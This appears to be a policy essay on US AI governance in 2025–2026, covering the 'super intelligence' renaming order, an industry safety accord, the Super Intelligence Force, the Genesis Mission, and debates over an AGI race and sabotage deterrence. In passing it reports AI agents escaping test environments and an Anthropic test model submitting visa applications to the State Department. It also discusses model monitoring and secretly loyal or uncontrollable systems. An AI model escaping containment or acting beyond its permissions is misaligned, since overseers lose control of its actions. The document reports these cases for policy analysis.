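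Ten days later Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He had tried out the name at the United Nations the week before, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

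In federal documents, "super intelligence" now means whatever the law already defined as AI, so even a spam filter could qualify. Researchers use the term for something beyond even the commission's definition of AGI. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition, which would replace the old one only if Congress acts. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

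The change makes the government's later statements easy to misread. When officials say that the United States is in a race for super intelligence, they sound as if they are announcing the program the commission wanted, but they may only mean American AI in general. The order did not create that program, and it required little of the government beyond updating letterheads and web pages.

Trump signed a second document that day with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the document calls for at companies building frontier models. The companies should monitor what their models can do during training and use, including whether the models break into other systems. A separate internal team should confirm that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor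 should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the findings and make sure the problems are fixed.

The accord imposes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei, whom the president had cut off from federal business seven months earlier, signed it but told reporters that it was only a start, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but did not sign. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text acknowledges that Congress or regulators might one day turn the promises into law, but Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super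 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) links this preference to Trump's hope of outpacing China by leaving developers free.

Competition with China was also the commission's reason for wanting a federal program. The commissioners thought the race was too important to leave to the market, whereas Trump thought the companies would win it if the government stayed out of their way.

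The accord also left the companies with a legal problem that a federal program might have solved. They had agreed to meet regularly and set common safety standards, but rivals who coordinate can break antitrust law. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of conspiring to slow down. The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements can protect companies from such suits when they cooperate under government supervision for national defense. Officials could in principle use that section for safety work, but only with companies that wanted to cooperate. They could even use it to let those companies pool their computing power, which Berg and Ho's forecast for a national project had assumed.

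### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the promised task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. He said it would organize the government's work on AI so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He said it would also reach out to consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

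Of all the administration's initiatives, the Super Intelligence Force had the most promising name for anyone hoping to see the commission's plan adopted. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Groves had similarly direct access to top officials when he ran the Manhattan Project. But Groves also had money and the authority to spend it. When Trump announced the task force, it had no budget and no basis in a law passed by Congress, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It could have bought data centers or chips only through an agency that already had the funds.

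The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force all have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the chairman, is the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson runs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael is the under secretary of defense in charge of research. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Michael had been one of the Pentagon's main negotiators in the dispute with Anthropic, and his position gives him a seat on the committee that Congress created to prepare the Pentagon for AGI. Ferguson was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from their test environments. This group is suited to supervising an industry, whereas a program to build AGI would more likely have started with someone who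 had run a large engineering project.

A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department, according to the department's spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the task force's response its first "action". In the following days, the group's four leaders warned companies that late reporting of such incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

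The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report on AGI is due. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The list does not include how much computing power and electricity it would take to build AGI, which a group preparing to build it would have needed to know.

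The leaders divided the remaining work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of following up the September accord. Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

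The task force is a dedicated organization like the one on the commission's list, but it has a different task. It could still grow into something larger, because its leaders control or advise several agencies with large budgets and Trump could change its assignment with another social media post. But a post would not be enough to direct those agencies' money and powers to a program to acquire AGI.

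### Guardrails, auditors and codes

Trump's language softened a little in November 2026. He said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Neither statement committed the government to anything, and the two are consistent if he meant guardrails that companies set for themselves.

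On December 3, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, and the companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The accord is still nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps a tougher policy later.

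In the same week, the government asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back some of their research. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government before anyone else. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, announced no pause. The companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

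This episode resembles the Manhattan Project more than most of the speeches do. Private researchers had found something of obvious military value, and a secretive agency wanted few people to work on it and to be close to those who did. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it would have had reason to be both interested in the findings and alarmed by them. If the government is doing classified work with the AI companies, cryptography would be a natural subject for it. A small team of mathematicians with access to an already trained model would also be far easier to hide than a new data center.

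But the NSA reportedly made a request, which is how it had handled a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it persuaded some academic cryptographers to show it their papers before publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for cryptography or AI, so the agency had to rely largely on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

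## The Genesis Mission compared with the proposal

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, just over a year after the commissioners called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". He also compared it to the Manhattan Project in the first paragraph of his order, and he put the Energy Department, which grew out of that project, in charge. At least superficially, the mission resembles the program the commission wanted more than any other federal program of these two years does.

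### What Trump ordered

In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the country was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He didn't name China or any other rival. The section that creates the program has a narrower purpose, "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". In that section AI is a tool for science, whereas the commissioners had made AI itself the goal.

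The Department of Energy (2025) said at the launch that the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This will be hard to check because scientists have no agreed measure of either. By July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), officials were promising to double the country's research and development output, which is different from both productivity and impact.

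Trump's main instruction to the department was to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. For example, a chemist looking for a better battery material might ask a model trained on decades of laboratory data to suggest candidates, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer, and have robots make and test them. The test results would improve the model's next suggestions. According to the American Institute of Physics, Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told a House hearing in December 2025 that the department had already built some systems in which supercomputers run experiments and act on the results by themselves.

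The department's 17 national laboratories supply most of the data, instruments and scientists. The mission most resembles the Manhattan Project in its laboratories. The government owns nearly all of them, while universities, nonprofits and companies manage them, as at wartime Los Alamos. Unlike Groves, who had to create his laboratories and factories, Gil inherited existing ones.

Trump also set deadlines, which the commissioners had not. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, 90 to find available computing power, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, he was to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem. These deadlines are for assembling a research tool, and the order sets none for discoveries. The department published its list in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission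 Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) on February 12, within the 90 days the order allowed for a final version. Officials told FedScoop early in 2026 that they planned to show their progress on the platform, but it is unclear whether they met the August 21 deadline for the demonstration.

### What the companies give and get

Trump left the energy secretary to set the terms for outside partners with the White House science adviser and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had argued three months earlier that competition among AI companies was working well, so he was unlikely to want terms that pushed them into a single government project.

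In February 2026 the department set up a partnership through which companies and universities take part in the mission, according to *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the mission before the first project awards in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. At least 24 organizations had signed agreements by then, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Members contribute computing power, expertise or AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and in return get access to the department's data, specialists and facilities, according to the assessment. At the mission's summit in July, Google promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, AIP reported.

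Government scientists with Google's tokens can query Google's model, but Google keeps the model and can cut off access when the credits run out. The Pentagon was also using a model it didn't possess when it fell out with Anthropic. The companies may also gain experimental data from the laboratories that hasn't been published on the internet and can't easily be bought.

The order does not settle who owns what the mission produces. Trump told the energy secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. The usual federal rules suggest the likely result. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, nonprofits and small companies can generally keep the inventions they make with federal money, and the government gets a free license to use them. In a cooperative research agreement, which the order names as an option, a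 company normally owns what its own employees invent and can negotiate for an exclusive license to what the laboratory's employees invent. DuPont had no such rights over the plutonium it produced for the Manhattan Project. If Genesis follows these rules, the government will own some of the results, share others and hold only a license to many more.

### The first year

The department's own fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating agencies, and 33 scientific challenges, up from the original 26. It also reports that the main funding competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable department competition. Scientists evidently wanted to take part, though the administration's proposed cuts to other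 research gave them another reason to apply.

One Genesis Mission team will apply AI to nuclear power, from designing and licensing plants to operating them. Another plans to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. In October the Energy Department added twelve larger projects, averaging about $13 million, which it described in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). One will build a digital twin, a detailed computer model, of an experimental fusion machine. Another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that biologists can train models on it.

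The October announcement follows Trump's renaming order, so it says that a geothermal project will use a super intelligence platform to map underground reservoirs.

The challenges the White House listed in July cover childhood cancer, veterans' health, longer-lasting bridges and 150 petabytes of data from space missions, among other subjects. Three continue the tradition of the original Manhattan Project: designing parts for conventional and nuclear weapons faster, qualifying new materials for the nuclear arsenal, and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. None of the 18 challenges is to build a general AI system.

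The mission's first new supercomputer, Lux, opened to researchers at Oak Ridge in November 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) lists uses from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place, and that it is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD. The ranking tests high-precision arithmetic, which AI training mostly doesn't need, and many companies never enter their AI data centers, so it is a poor guide to how Lux compares with what OpenAI or Google uses. The department had announced the AMD deal in October 2025, a month before Trump's order, so Genesis largely took on an existing project.

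Most of these achievements are inputs such as computers, agreements and grants. Research teams chosen in July could hardly have transformed their fields by November, so it would be unfair to count the lack of discoveries against the mission yet. Gil has also had to defend the mission against colleagues in science. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputed accounts that his office had diverted research money to Genesis.

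### The four elements, one at a time

| The commission asked for | The Genesis Mission has | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A program dedicated to acquiring AGI | A program dedicated to applying AI in science | A program, with a different goal |
| Funding | Money drawn mainly from existing budgets | Partial |
| Broad multiyear contracting authority | Agreements that agencies could already make | None |
| A DX rating | No mention of one in the order | None in public |

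The first row needs the most care because Trump did call Genesis a "dedicated, coordinated national effort", and its researchers are training new models. But the order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks within a single field, such as chemistry or fusion physics. The best-known specialized model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It earned its makers a Nobel Prize, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. Even thirty-three such models would fall far short of AGI as the commission defined it.

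Genesis applies existing models and also pays for new ones. The new models are tools for particular sciences, while the most capable general models in the program come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute for Progress concluded that ready-made language models would not be enough for many of the program's challenges and that researchers would have to build their own.

AI agents make it harder to separate applying AI from developing it. Trump wanted agents that could test hypotheses and automate research, and in July 2025 Congress had funded early work on "self-improving" models. An agent able to do research in many sciences might also be able to do AI research, including work on its own successor. The microelectronics challenge could also lead to better chips for training. A science program could therefore reach AGI without aiming for it, though the companies are working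 on the same kind of agent with far more money.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that an executive order creates neither funding nor legal authority. The Genesis Mission order contains some version of "subject to available appropriations" seven times.

The order grants no multiyear contracting authority. The nearest substitute is an agreement called an "other transaction", which the Office of Science has used for Genesis awards. It lets officials skip many of the normal purchasing rules and pay a team as it reaches agreed milestones, so it is quicker to sign and easier to change. But it does not let an agency promise money that Congress hasn't yet provided.

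The order also does not ask for a DX rating, although the Pentagon could have assigned one quietly, perhaps for machines at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Energy Department got Lux running within a year of the order, which suggests that it could buy chips at this scale without priority over other customers, though that would be harder for a much bigger machine.

### Whether the laboratories could train a frontier model

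The department may already have enough computing power to try. Slides posted by Idaho National Laboratory, *Genesis Mission* (2026), put its supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPS, or 4 × 10^21 calculations a second, in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of capacity, the department's machines would give:

4 × 10^21 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 calculations

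This is about 35 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 3, but only about 7 percent of what Berg and Ho thought a national project could reach by the end of 2027.

The true figure would be lower. The laboratory's total probably includes machines that the department had ordered but not yet installed, and some chips reach their top speed only with arithmetic too imprecise for most training. The computers are also in different U.S. states, and joining them for one training run would be slow and inefficient. Physicists, climate scientists and weapons designers already use them and would object to losing them for a hundred days. Still, a tenth of the calculated amount would exceed the computation used to train Grok 3.

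The main reason Genesis isn't building a frontier model is Trump's order, which told the laboratories to do something else, rather than a shortage of computers. To build one, the department would also need enough money to keep going after the first attempt, and engineers who know how to train such a model. Most of those engineers work for companies that pay far more than a laboratory can.

### Bills to make it permanent

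A later president could revoke Trump's order on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Gil said in June 2026 that the mission needed more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law to outlast political change, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, had introduced a bill for this purpose eight days after the order. Apart from its title, the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a single sentence that gives the order "the force and effect of law". In a statement from his office, Kennedy described the bill as empowering the national laboratories to combine AI, data and top researchers. The laboratories could already do that, but the bill would prevent a new president from ending the mission alone.

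It would do this rather clumsily. The seven references to available appropriations would become law along with everything else, so the mission would still have no money of its own. Congress would also write into law a role for the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a job that a future president might not fill.

By January 2026 the *GENESIS Act* had two Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones, according to AIP's page on the bill. In July it was still with the House Science Committee, according to PolicySoup's page. It will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. A search found no other bills to codify the mission, but it did not cover the text of the fiscal 2027 defense bill or a draft called the Great American AI Act, either of which could contain such a provision.

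In July 2026 Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed the Homestake AI Act, which would use AI to speed up research on cancer, dementia and other diseases but wouldn't codify the Genesis Mission. According to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act* (2026), the bill grew out of the two senators' campaign to make American science ten times faster by 2030, a more ambitious target than the Genesis Mission's goal of doubling productivity in a decade.

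### The commission's idea, or only its slogan

Genesis can reasonably be seen as a version of the commission's proposal that a president could start alone. Like the commission, Trump invoked the Manhattan Project and described a race. He gave the job to the department that inherited the Manhattan Project and brought in the companies trying to build AGI. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists Genesis first among the orders it presents as part of the race. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, placed the mission in a tradition of "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions". In an April 2026 letter released by Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, members of Congress told the energy secretary that the mission was "not merely a research initiative" and went well beyond the Manhattan Project (*Letter to Secretary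 Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission*, 2026). On this reading, the missing money and contracting authority are weak evidence that Genesis is a different project, since no president can supply them by order.

Trump could have made AGI the Genesis Mission's goal by adding a sentence to his executive order, but he didn't. He also needed no new law to issue a DX rating, the Defense Department's highest priority rating for contracts, but none is publicly known.

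The mission more likely grew out of an earlier Energy Department proposal than out of the commission's. Under Biden, the department proposed an AI-for-science program called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, and published its plans in July 2024, four months before the commission reported. The Institute for Progress says the program never got beyond planning. The institute also found that most of the mission's original 26 challenges came from research already under way at the laboratories, and it remarked that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". Gil has no test for choosing between a fusion reactor and a cure for a childhood cancer that is comparable to the one Groves had, which was whether a decision brought a bomb closer.

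The order, the White House's July announcement and Kennedy's bill never mention the commission or AGI. An official or commissioner may still have connected Genesis to the 2024 proposal in a speech, an interview or a private meeting. It is also normal for an executive order not to name its sources. Crossan and Franco (2025), in *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, noted that the order matched advice from a separate commission on biotechnology without citing it.

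The evidence suggests that Genesis is a science program, but it has more in common with the commission's proposal than a slogan. The department is assembling computers, data, security rules and working relationships with AI companies that an AGI program would also need. The energy secretary must review the list of challenges every year and could add AGI to it without a new order or a vote in Congress, but he would then have to find the funding.

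## How researchers, policy institutes and companies responded

Outside the government, researchers spent these two years arguing about whether a real Manhattan Project for AGI would have been wise. Few of them supported the commission's version. Its critics started from different premises, and some also rejected one another's alternatives.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Garrison Lovely found nothing in the commission's report to support Jacob Helberg's statement that China was racing toward AGI, so he looked at the Chinese government's own statements. In its main AI plan, from 2017, the government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and set a target of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for the size of the AI industry. One market forecaster expected China's AI market to reach about that size by then anyway. Lovely thought a government expecting AGI would have set a much higher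 target, since some forecasters believe AGI could more than double economic output per person in a year.

He also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they aren't evidence about China. His comparison with the "missile gap" is more useful. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, and the warning helped justify a large buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles.

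One weakness in Lovely's case is that a 2017 plan is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. He acknowledged that public statements should be treated with skepticism, but argued that the commission's failure to produce evidence was informative because the commissioners had every reason to publish any they had. That is a fair point, but the commissioners also file a classified report, and evidence about a secret Chinese program would probably have gone there.

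In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said they wanted to use AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools, and had built their national programs around that goal. He pointed to robots in particular, which are a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

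Spending figures support Chan's view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Four American companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. A Chinese government that believed AGI would decide the future would hardly have accepted such a gap. Chan partly accepted the objection that export controls, rather than a lack of ambition, kept Chinese spending low. He listed scarce chips and capital, along with Beijing's own priorities, among the reasons Chinese companies concentrated on efficient models.

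Chan did describe China's drive to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers as "Manhattan Project-like". China had been working on this for decades, but he credited two rounds of American restrictions with making it a national priority. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around the controls. So the Chinese state was willing to mobilize for a technology when it needed to replace specific machines it could no longer buy, but it had no comparably specific target for AGI.

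People who think China is racing to build AGI can cite its companies as evidence. Chan conceded that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Chinese models have also stayed within months of the best American ones. China therefore has firms with the ambition and some of the ability to build AGI, which the government could take over or finance if it changed its mind. This isn't evidence that the government has done so, because a company can also follow closely behind in order to sell software.

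In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) found that neither the US nor the Chinese government was consistently acting as if it were in a race for superintelligence. They saw nothing like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, and Washington had loosened its chip controls several times, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They worried that talk of a race could start one, because Chinese leaders would have a good reason to race if they came to believe that Washington was pursuing AGI in order to dominate them.

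*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses the Manhattan Project as an example of how a mistaken belief about a rival can also make a project less careful. Several of its scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German progress had led them to accept too much risk. Germany had given up on building a wartime bomb years before the Trinity test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this in late 1944, but nearly everyone else stayed. The paper recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on finding out what China is really doing.

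That would not satisfy Michael Kuiken, who had warned that intelligence might fail. Based on what is publicly known as of late 2026, Chan is probably right about the government's aims, and Helberg's claim was unsupported when he made it. Whether the United States should prepare in case this assessment is wrong is a separate question that depends on how much the preparations would cost.

### The threat of sabotage

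Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in March 2025 that China might attack an American AGI project. He made the argument in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper rejected the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because that idea assumed rivals would accept a permanent disadvantage without trying to prevent it.

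Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later restated the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could have its AI scientists design weapons that nobody else could match, and perhaps neutralize other countries' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. If it lost control of the system, they would be in danger as well.
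3. They would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.
4. They would be able to, because large data centers are hard to hide or bury, AI companies have weak security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain.

"Superintelligence Strategy" named the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Methods of sabotage could range from corrupting a model during training to bombing a data center. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default and lists precedents, including the cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear program and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The original Manhattan Project didn't face this problem because Germany and Japan knew very little about it and couldn't bomb its sites in Tennessee.

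Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, because a government that believes the winner will gain decisive military power has a reason to race, but also a reason to go to war first if it is losing. They noted that the commission's recommendation had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy.

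Critics have disputed every step. The political scientist James Fearon challenged the first, arguing that nuclear forces could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection whose contributors disagree with one another. Sarah Kreps argued there that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that any country could get far enough ahead, since American and Chinese models are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a few months might be enough once AI systems could do AI research entirely by themselves, because the leader's advantage would then grow very quickly.

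In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr disputed whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. They argued that a government that gives up its project out of fear loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would still burden a government that wanted to continue, because it would have to spend money and time protecting its data centers and might choose a less alarming method of development.

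Researchers also disagreed about whether an attack would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wrote that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubted that spies could tell a president when the decisive moment had come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation would be harder than MAIM requires. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but a data center looks the same whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing more advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that a vague threshold could still deter, as it does with cyberattacks on power grids. They also cited projections that the final stage would take months or years, leaving rivals time to notice. David Abecassis of the Machine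 Intelligence Research Institute had suggested it might take days or weeks.

If Mazarr is right, a program like the commission's would be safer from attack than Hendrycks and his co-authors believed. But Mazarr did not conclude that the United States should race. He feared that two governments watching each other this nervously would end up in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accepted that threats of sabotage could lead to war, but pointed out that an AGI race could too. They added that the threats would at least slow development and leave more time for safety research.

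The argument also proves less about the commission's plan than it seems to, because steps one to four apply equally to a private company. If Chinese leaders feared superintelligence enough to attack a government laboratory, they would also have to consider attacking OpenAI's data center in Abilene. A federal program would mainly add a declared government intention, which a foreign ministry would interpret differently from a company's sales plan.

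### Using a lead to buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a strong counterargument in June 2024, when he argued that racing could make AI safer. If the United States was well ahead, he wrote, it could "cash in" part of its lead by stopping to solve safety problems, and could then negotiate an international agreement from a strong position. For example, if it was two years ahead of China, it could spend a year on testing and still finish first. If it was only two months ahead, it would have to choose between that year of testing and finishing first.

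Rendall and colleagues objected that this plan would work only if China let the Americans finish without starting a war. China would then have to accept an American safety agreement, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to give up part of its lead, and they thought the Trump administration had shown little sign of this. They also noted that an American monopoly on superintelligence could be useful to an American dictator.

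### One project or several companies

Aschenbrenner expected the government to combine AI development into one national project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examined whether that would be a good idea by comparing one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security. Forethought, a small research group in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note two weeks after the commission's report.

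A single project would end the competition among American companies, which can push them to release models before testing them properly. Davidson and Hadshar thought this benefit was smaller than it looks, because the government could regulate competing companies instead. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

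A large government project could increase or reduce the American lead over China. Pooling all the companies' chips would speed up the American effort and might produce the sort of lead Aschenbrenner wanted. But the project would also make decisions more slowly and try fewer ideas. China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. And a government that had justified its project to voters as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause when pausing mattered most, even with a comfortable lead.

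The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer networks to defend than five companies and could use the government's best protection against spies, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. Davidson and Hadshar guessed that it would be harder to steal from but that thieves would put in much more effort, and they could not say which effect was larger. They did think a single project would be safer from less capable thieves, such as criminal groups, who would be as tempted as China but less able to break in.

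Concern about power decided the question for Davidson and Hadshar. They argued that when several companies sell similar models, the public gets access to good ones, and experts at each company can recognize and expose wrongdoing at another. A single project under the president would remove both protections. Its leaders could keep the best system for themselves, and somebody inside might train it to be secretly loyal to one person, which few outsiders could detect. A law could require the project to share access and submit to inspection, but Davidson and Hadshar asked what would make it obey once it was more powerful than its inspectors. Their best guess was that centralizing would probably do more harm than good. They held this view loosely, but were firmer that supporters of centralizing should not be too sure of theirs: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't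 be."

The best argument against them is that every additional developer is another chance for somebody to build a system that escapes human control. Rendall and colleagues noted that when there are several developers, the least cautious one can determine what happens to everybody. One careful project would be safer than five companies if one of the five were careless. But a single reckless project would have no competitor to embarrass it, so safety would depend heavily on who runs the project.

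Davidson and Hadshar analyzed a stronger proposal than the commission's. The kind of contracts Kuiken wanted would give the companies public money and priority access to equipment but leave them competing, so the contracts would have few of the safety benefits of a single project. The contracts would also concentrate less power than a single project would.

### Whether the comparison with the bomb fits

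In September 2026, Gibbons argued that comparing AI to nuclear weapons was steering AI policy in the wrong direction. Gibbons also argued that the government needed time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race to AGI would leave less of it.

She found the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, which many people think is too much responsibility for one person. Members of Congress have proposed requiring a second approval before the United States uses nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear powers already divide the decision. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, she wrote, also decide alone whether to release something that could eventually harm millions of people. This supports public control over AI companies, but not a Manhattan Project, which would move the decision from a chief executive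 to the president, whose sole authority over nuclear launches also worried her.

She argues that the comparison fails because the harm happens differently. A missile does its damage within half an hour of the order. An AI model does damage later, if at all, when someone uses it after its public release to make a pathogen or break into a water system. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent public release. General Groves built them for the Army, which kept them under guard. A government that kept AGI under guard would lose most of the economic benefits, while releasing it would create the risks that Gibbons described.

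In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) drew a different lesson from eighty years of nuclear history. They argued that countries' harder and more urgent task, with AI as with nuclear weapons, is to govern the technology at home before attempting international arrangements.

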